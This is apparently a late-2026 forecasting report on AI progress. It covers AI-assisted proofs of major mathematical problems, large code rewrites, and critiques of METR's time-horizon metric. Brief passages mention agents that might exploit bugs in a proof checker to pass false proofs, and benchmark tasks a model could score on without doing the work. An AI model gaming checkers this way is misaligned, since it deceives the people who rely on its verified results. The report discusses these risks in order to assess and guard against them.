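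The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, so its members may have changed their predicted dates since. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both the superforecasters and the experts had already raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040. The superforecasters started from a lower estimate and raised it about twice as much.

### Three base rates

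A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. When there are few cases, a common way to forecast from them is the rule of succession. If something happened in s of n cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen next time. This adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short unbroken run doesn't produce a forecast of 0% or 100%.

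**Bold dated predictions by individuals.** Eight of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded were that AI would reach a particular level of ability or impact by a deadline. For example, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and another prediction was that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs. None of the eight came true on time, although jessicata called one close. The rule gives 1/10, or 10%.

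The sample is small and informal, and jessicata notes that it probably contains too many optimists. The 10% also measures only whether predictions came true on time, so McLau's prediction counts as a failure even though AI solved a Millennium Prize problem the following year.

**Survey medians for named tasks.** Six of the ten tasks in the 2016 table had median dates that have now passed. AI did four of those tasks on time and missed the dates for laundry and LEGO. The rule of succession therefore gives a 5/8, or 63%, chance that AI does a task by its median date. Perfectly calibrated medians would give 50%, and six cases are too few to tell 63% from 50%.

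The other four tasks need more care, because the only way a forecast for 2050 can have been proved wrong so far is by being too late. Success at the Putnam is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it seems. If the chance of success is the same every year, a median wait of 33.8 years implies a 19% chance of success within the first 10.5 years. The survey had three tasks with median waits of more than 30 years (the third was writing a bestseller), so it wouldn't be very surprising if AI achieved one of them this early. The Millennium Prize forecast is much more clearly a miss.

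The table names some of the hardest tasks AI had solved at ten-year intervals from 1956, so each row marks the end of one decade and the start of the next. The choice of tasks and the verdicts are this report's own.

| Year | Among the hardest tasks solved by then | Did ambition grow substantially over the previous ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Proving textbook theorems in logic | |
| 1966 | First-year calculus problems; algebra problems written in simple English | Yes |
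| 1976 | Recommending antibiotics for blood infections; following typed instructions about toy blocks | Doubtful: harder subjects, but very narrow ones |
| 1986 | Configuring computer orders for a large company; playing chess at master level | Doubtful: more useful, but mostly by the same methods |
| 1996 | Proving the Robbins conjecture; winning a single game against the world chess champion | Yes |
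| 2006 | Driving 132 miles of desert track with nobody on board | Yes |
| 2016 | Beating a top Go player; naming the objects in photographs about as well as people do | Yes |
| 2026 | Proving the Riemann hypothesis; software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more | Yes |

If the doubtful decades count as growth, the record is seven out of seven, and the rule gives 8/9, or 89%. If they don't, the record is five out of seven, and the rule gives 6/9, or 67%.

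Both figures probably make the record look more informative than it is. Researchers rarely lose an ability once they have it, so the hardest task AI has solved can only stay the same or become harder. Some growth in every decade is therefore almost guaranteed, and both figures depend on how much growth counts as "substantial". The decades are also not independent, because each built on the methods and computers of the one before.

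### Which rate fits which version

The three rates range from 10% to 89% because they measure different things. An individual who makes a bold prediction chooses both the achievement and the date, and usually picks an early date. In a survey, the researchers choose the achievement, and the median forecast is meant to be a date by which the task has about an even chance of being done. A whole decade counts as a success if there is a breakthrough in any field, whether or not anyone predicted it. Simon and Newell didn't get their chess champion by 1967, but that decade still counts as a success because of progress on calculus and algebra problems.

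The weak version of the forecast comes true if AI solves even one much more ambitious task in a single domain. The decade table measures almost exactly this, so 67–89% is the right starting point. The lower figure is safer because the weak version requires a large advance, not just any advance.

The target in the middle version is fixed in advance as most kinds of computer-based work at about 80% reliability, so survey medians fit it best. The panel's figure of somewhat under 20% by 2036 is the natural starting point, but there are two reasons to go higher. The panel's definition is stricter, since it covers every non-physical occupation and sets the standard at the 90th percentile. Mathematics and programming have also recently advanced faster than panels and surveys predicted. How much higher to go depends on whether they also underestimate progress on work that computers can't grade, which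 has rarely been tested so far.

The strong version adds physical work and near-complete reliability. It most resembles the bold predictions of individuals, of which about a tenth at best came true on time. Most of those had deadlines only a year or so away, and ten years leaves much more room for delay. But the strong version is also more ambitious than most of them. In the 2016 table, the dates have passed for two robot tasks, folding laundry and assembling LEGO, and those are the two tasks that AI failed to do on time.

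## Language, mathematics and software at the end of 2026

In July 2016, computer scientists held a contest in New York to test whether programs could work out what a pronoun referred to. A typical question used the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asked what was too big. People get nearly all such questions right. The best program scored 58%, and random guessing would have scored about 45%. Two months later Google began to move its translation service to neural networks, which made far fewer mistakes than the old software but still translated one sentence at a time. No program could write a sensible page on a subject of the user's choice, or turn a plain description into a sizeable working program.

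Ten years later, language systems have settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics and rewritten programs of more than half a million lines.

### From exam questions to open problems

The FrontierMath benchmark tests models on mathematics problems whose answers are already known. Models solved less than 2% of them when it came out in November 2024 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights, but if there was a gap, it lasted only months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Williams calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

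### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that the equations would give part of the fluid infinite speed after a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so a blow-up would show that the equations sometimes fail. A single example would settle the question, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents one. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti.

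OpenAI's researchers chose the problem. On 1 September, they heard a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians at the company directed the 10,000 agents. According to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) on Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Willison estimates that the tokens for all the problems together would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

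The general approach also came from people. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working out how to design an external force that makes a fluid blow up. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, used this method and AI to produce a blow-up in a frictionless fluid, and made the result public a day before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work beforehand. But the pair had used OpenAI's products, and the company could not rule out that anonymized data from that use had helped improve its models. This makes it hard to judge how novel the agents' contribution was.

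Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* why many experts were dissatisfied with OpenAI's proof. The official problem allows an external force, so the proof answers it. But most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up through its own motion. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's blow-up disappears without its contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that "the most important problem is unsolved."

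It stayed unsolved for two more months, until Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof on 20 November that needs no external force. They again used AI heavily and provided a version in Lean. Tao (2026) outlines the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first builds an approximate solution in which the same pattern recurs at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had already thought this approach might work, and AI made it possible to complete it.

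### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, though reporters disagree on the number. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives 377, and Williams gives 706. Almost all the results came from a simple prompt to a model, so people did little beyond choosing the problems.

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, including whenever they run a language model. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices, and decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method in October that lowers it to 2.25. In November the company added an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. These counts ignore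 constant factors, which can make a method with a low exponent too slow in practice.

The November result is the more surprising of the two, because many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and proving a limit requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Outside researchers have independently re-proved the October result, and OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean.

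### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. Bernhard Riemann discovered that the irregularities depend on where the zeta function equals zero. His hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error of the standard estimate to about 1.1 million. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis for the zeta function and for a large family of related functions.

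Earlier attempts with less human guidance had produced partial results. In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. According to Anthropic, Claude began by trying 650 ideas. Over two sessions it found an improved lower bound related to the zeros, but not a proof. OpenAI's October release included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which narrows the band that can contain the zeros but does not confine them to the line.

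Alpöge, by contrast, is a number theorist, and he guided Claude through many rounds of work. His guidance probably mattered, but the comparison can't show how much, because Anthropic's models may also have improved between August and November.

Alessandro Maria Masullo may have proved the same result without AI at about the same time. Williams reports that he had shared a proof with other mathematicians months earlier, and that they are still working through his 900-page draft.

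Checking Alpöge's proof took about a day, although nobody could have read it in that time. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a particular statement, but people have to make sure that the statement is the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. Experts had already examined the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
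2. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines on their own machines without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
4. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last check guards against faults in Lean itself. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Even so, he wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a false proof. It also accepted the Riemann proof.

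Most of the proof's length was avoidable. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short version proves the same theorems and that six checking programs accepted it. The original length is therefore a poor measure of how hard the task was.

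### Rewriting large programs

Sumner, whose prompt led to the August result, is the programmer who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes moving Bun's roughly 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. The move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, did something similar with the program that runs its Copilot agent. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000, which is at most 15 cents a line, not counting salaries. The same engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, but this is an informed guess because nobody ran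 the project both ways.

Rewrites suit AI unusually well because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An agent can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. Large programs also tend to have thousands of automatic tests, each checking one small piece of behavior, such as whether the program gives the right error message when a file is missing. A failed test shows roughly where the problem is, so the agent can make a change and run the test again. Many agents can do this at once on different parts of the program.

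A software rewrite is a very long task, but it has a closed goal and requires little novelty. A team building a new product has no old version to compare with and has to decide what the tests should be. Tests also miss problems nobody thought to test for, and they don't show whether engineers will find the new code easy to change in five years.

### Persuading and explaining

Conversation has improved as much as programming. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a June 2026 paper by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the stronger evidence, since people can say they have changed their minds without meaning it, but donating costs them money. Still, an argument can be persuasive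 without being correct or clear, so the study is weak evidence of how well AI explains things.

Alpöge tried to get Claude to write up the Riemann proof for human readers, but the attempts came to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish them. Rubinstein has been using Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof. By 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages, but it still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove outright.

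So far, long proofs have become readable only when mathematicians put a lot of effort into them, though nobody has compared people and AI on the same write-up. Tao ranks the three results of 20 November by how well mathematicians have "digested" them. The first is a blow-up proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge, Buckmaster and a third mathematician have written it up readably with heavy help from AI. The Navier–Stokes paper is "technically human-readable" but needs more work before it is a professionally written proof. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

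Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had warned about this in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 of them accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work well because hardly anyone could prove a deep theorem without understanding it. Ten weeks after the declaration, mathematicians were fully confident in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them yet understood.

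### Why a reliable checker helps so much

A computer can check a proof, which is why Claude could produce a flawless one but not a readable account of it. Developers can use a checker during training to supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Later, when the model works on a new problem, it can make a huge number of attempts and use the checker to discard the failures.

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time, and 5,000 will do so 99% of the time. This is useful only if something can identify the success. Lean can do so in minutes or hours, but an expert who spent a day checking each of 5,000 attempts would need more than 13 years. Training also has to make good attempts reasonably likely first, because if the chance of success were one in a trillion, even 10,000 agents would almost certainly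 fail.

A checker also lets agents split long tasks into short ones. Once Lean has accepted an intermediate result, other agents can safely build on it, and passing tests give similar assurance about finished parts of a program. Mistakes therefore don't accumulate as they would in a long essay.

The short version of the Riemann proof fits this pattern. Claude could help make the proof 200 times shorter within days because a computer can count lines and confirm that the theorems haven't changed. But no computer can reliably measure whether a mathematician will understand an explanation.

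### Where progress has sped up

If checkers matter this much, progress should have sped up most in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for faster progress on four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Length of mostly software tasks | Yes |
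| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No sign of it |

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on each measure and tested how well each curve predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 with a sudden jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as older models.

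WeirdML is also a programming test, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. That would fit the explanation above, since five attempts allow little search. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, and none of its four measures focuses on such tasks.

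The analysis doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up, because several curves that keep getting steeper fit the data about as well as one with a single speed-up. The difference hardly matters over a year or two, but it is large over a decade. If scores rise 10 points every year, they gain 20 points in two years and 100 in ten. If they rise 10 points in the first year and each year's gain is 20% larger than the last, they gain 22 points in two years and about 260 in ten.

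## Measuring the length of task that AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of human work. Because task length has no upper limit, the time horizon is easier to project ten years ahead than a benchmark score, which can't rise above 100%. Most people can also picture hours of work better than points on an index.

### How METR measures a time horizon

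Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method in detail. Both are statisticians at Berkeley.

1. METR chooses tasks. The set it used for the first half of 2026 has 228, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. A program marks each result as a success or a failure.
2. METR times skilled people. Several software engineers attempt each task, usually making about four attempts between them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure.
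3. Each model attempts each task several times, with the same instructions and no human help.
4. METR fits a curve for each model, showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the point where it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one minute to two lowers the left side as much as going from ten hours to twenty. At a 50% success rate the left side is 0, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

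The numbers below are invented to show how a fit works. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each length.

| Human time | Successes in 100 attempts (invented) | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20 | 20% |

With t in hours, the best fit has α at about 1.4 and β at about 0.7, which gives a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. The curve can also be used to estimate success rates at untested lengths, such as 67% on two-hour tasks. The 99% horizon is between two and three minutes, so a four-hour 50% horizon is a poor guide to what a model can do almost without fail.

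Real models show similar gaps. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

METR finds the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use the release dates to calculate the horizons. The exponential growth therefore comes from the data, not the method.

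### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026, METR revised the task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Most of the removed and updated tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or a way for a model to get full marks without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

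| Period of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row match closely partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and used their old estimates in both columns. In the other two rows, the revised tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR concluded that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But progress since 2024 was faster than the long-run trend on both sets of tasks.

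The revised task set lasted only a few months. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By February, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about half that, though the estimate was very uncertain because few tasks were beyond the model's ability. METR added its last model to this chart in May.

METR then built a set of harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours, or nearly three and a half working days, on the new tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a press report that puts the maximum at about a working week.

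Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than METR's figure, but the start and end points come from different tasks, which alone may explain the difference.

### What ten more years of doubling would mean

The table extends the 27-hour horizon over the 120 months to December 2036. It assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. The last row is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that the horizon doubles less than a third as often as in METR's long-run trend.

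| Doubling time | Doublings in 120 months | 50% horizon in December 2036 | In human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (recent trend) | 33.3 | About 290 billion hours | 146 million years |
| 7 months (trend from 2019 to 2025) | 17.1 | About 3.9 million hours | 1,950 years |
| 24 months | 5 | About 860 hours | Five months |

The first figure cannot be taken literally. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours long, and if the horizon kept growing at the recent rate, it would pass that length in mid-2030. After that, the tasks would take longer than a career, so METR could not time one person doing them. It could time a team instead, but a team's total hours depend on its size and on how much time its members spend coordinating, so they would not be comparable with one person's hours.

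The figure is also extremely sensitive to the doubling time. If horizons doubled every four months instead of every 3.6, the result would be 29 billion hours, a tenth as much. METR's estimate of the present doubling time could easily be off by 0.4 months, and the present rate may not last.

A model can also outperform people without an enormous horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* criticizes the use of a fixed success rate, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. If skilled engineers complete only 30% of a set of 100-hour tasks, a model that completes 40% outperforms them, even though its 50% horizon is below 100 hours. The post compared models with people at each task length and estimated that models would reach human level on METR's software tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 if compared with a stronger group of people. By this measure, progress is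 faster than the usual horizons suggest.

The slowest row is the most useful for a forecast because it shows how much growth would remain after a severe slowdown. A 50% horizon of 860 hours would cover software projects that take one engineer about five months. GPT-5's 80% horizon was between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon, and Opus 4.6's was about a fourteenth. At similar ratios, the 80% horizon in 2036 would be roughly 60 to 160 hours, compared with two to five hours today.

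A company that can now give AI a morning's programming with fair confidence could then give it one and a half to four weeks' worth. This would substantially change software work whose results a computer can check, but it would still fall short of the middle version of the forecast, which requires an 80% success rate on open-ended projects that take months. If the length of task AI can finish doubled every seven months, it would reach many times that length, though only for the kind of work METR measures.

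### How well the curve fits

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI from which models had solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task took people, without assuming the shape of the relationship in advance.

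Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The finding therefore changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than those for 2026. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

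The extrapolation depends on how difficulty rises with task length. The longest tasks tested take a person about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If it barely rose between 30 and 300 hours, a small improvement could let a model finish tasks across that whole range, but if it rose steeply, the length of task that models can finish could stall even while they kept improving at the same rate. Extrapolating to 2036 assumes that the trend line stays straight at lengths no one has tested.

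*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found a similar problem in the trend over time. Four reasonable statistical models fitted METR's January data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. A good fit to past horizons is therefore weak evidence for any one row in the table above.

Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) acknowledges that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. In the invented example above, suppose the model's successes on 16-hour tasks rose from 20 to 40 and nothing else changed. The curve would become flatter, which would raise the 50% horizon from 4 hours to 6.5 but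 lower the 80% horizon from 60 minutes to 58, even though the model got no worse at tasks of any length.

As models solve more of the available tasks, the results also depend more on how METR analyzes the data. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models.

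Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than independent attempts would. If every attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, a model would get the same result on all its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. So when models succeed half the time on METR's tasks, it is largely because they reliably solve some tasks and reliably fail others, and much less because of luck on each attempt. The models in Rabanser and colleagues' study were often inconsistent, so this may not hold for other kinds of work.

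*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists five possible sources of bias in estimates from METR's repeated runs, including correlated attempts and the mix of tasks. The old and revised task sets share 155 tasks, so results on the revised set do not independently confirm those on the old one.

### Errors in the human times

A time horizon can be only as accurate as the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to see how much errors in those estimates would matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain.

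| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in the human times | Ranges around the horizons become 14% wider |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume all the times are too long or too short by about as much as engineers differ from one another | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The failed attempts matter because METR averages only the successful ones. If three engineers finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, the recorded time is still two hours, although the fourth would probably have needed much longer.

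If the human times are off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true horizon for the latest result could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But if every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times would shift predicted dates by a little over four months. METR made the same argument in 2025, when it calculated that even a tenfold error would shift them by only about two years at the slower growth rate of the time.

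This defense fails if the error grows with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If it did, the times recorded for those tasks are shorter than the engineers who did the easier tasks would have needed. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

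The measurements are weakest for long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. Paying several engineers to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, especially when some will fail. But the newest models' horizons depend mainly on these long tasks. If the estimators overestimate the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, recent growth has been slower than reported, and if they underestimate it, growth has been faster.

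METR has responded by publishing wide ranges and adding more long tasks. The January revision helped somewhat, lowering the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR still called its ranges "very wide".

### Which tasks METR chooses

*Against the METR graph* (2026), by Nathan Witkin in Transformer, is the broadest criticism of METR's chart. A common defense of the chart is that other benchmarks show similar growth. METR itself found similar but noisier exponential trends on SWE-bench Verified and on various subsets of its own tasks in its 2025 paper.

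Witkin replied in Transformer that the other benchmarks share METR's faults. Many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. Tests with the same bias can agree closely and still be wrong.

The point about training is the strongest objection to a general forecast, because companies could raise horizons on this kind of task without improving AI much elsewhere. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about software, because the rewrites of Bun and GitHub's agent program show that models can also do long, checkable programming jobs outside benchmarks.

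Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR applied its method to questions about videos, the time people needed did not predict well whether AI would succeed. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, 76% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for AI agents. But 44% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for the agents, mainly because the agents had trouble reading the screen and operating the controls. An agent that could work for longer would still need to improve at both. The study concludes that the trends in software carry over only partly to general computer use.

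### What a time horizon leaves out

The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon is the time a person would need to do the task. METR ignores how long the model takes, so a model might finish the same task in 20 minutes or in two days without any change in its horizon.

The measure also excludes human help, which many of AI's most ambitious results have relied on. The Riemann proof, for example, would not have qualified as a METR run because of Levent Alpöge's guidance. A time horizon can therefore understate what people and AI can do together. It can also overstate what AI can do on tasks that lack clear instructions and an automatic test.

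Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks a computer can score favor well-defined tasks over messy real work, where company data suggest AI can finish only much shorter tasks. METR recognizes this gap and has added some judgment tasks, which it scores separately.

A time horizon doesn't measure how much AI speeds up its users. Kwa writes that calculating this would take much richer data, such as screen recordings of people at work. An engineer might save a lot of time using a model that can't finish the whole job, or very little if the model's results take hours to check.

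The time a task takes people may also be the wrong scale for physical work. Folding a shirt takes a person less than a minute but is still hard for robots. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a measure of progress in robotics may need to rank tasks by something other than human time.

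## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work

METR's 27-hour horizon comes from tasks that a computer can mark, unlike a task such as writing a sales strategy. Some people think this difference matters little, because long programming jobs and other office work require much the same skills, such as planning, following instructions and recovering from mistakes. Others think benchmarks overstate how well AI would do ordinary work, because their designers choose tasks with clear goals and quick scores, which are also the tasks AI learns most easily.

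For a forecast about 2036, the current delay between AI doing benchmark tasks and doing ordinary work of the same length matters less than whether that delay is growing. If it stays at a year or two, the forecast hardly changes. If it gets longer every year, we can infer little from benchmark trends about most jobs in 2036.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose researchers give agents real jobs every day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's figures for how often agents completed tasks without human help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

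OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an earlier version of the method. OpenAI grouped researchers' requests by how long a person would probably need, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out requests with an uncertain outcome. It has since updated the method, but if it still leaves those requests out, its figures favor checkable work, because outcomes are most often uncertain when success is a matter of opinion.

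Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Both jobs are done on a computer and produce testable results, so checkability alone can't explain the difference.

The overall success rate also depends on what researchers choose to delegate, which changes as they learn what agents can do. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones. If easy requests grow from 5% to 43% of the total, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But if researchers gave better agents harder tasks, the success rate would understate the agents' progress. In September OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

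METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimated horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On METR's own tasks, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. By this estimate, OpenAI's agents were about 12 months behind METR's results in March 2026 and 14 months behind in October. The delay was modest and grew slowly. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it is much less certain because it is far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

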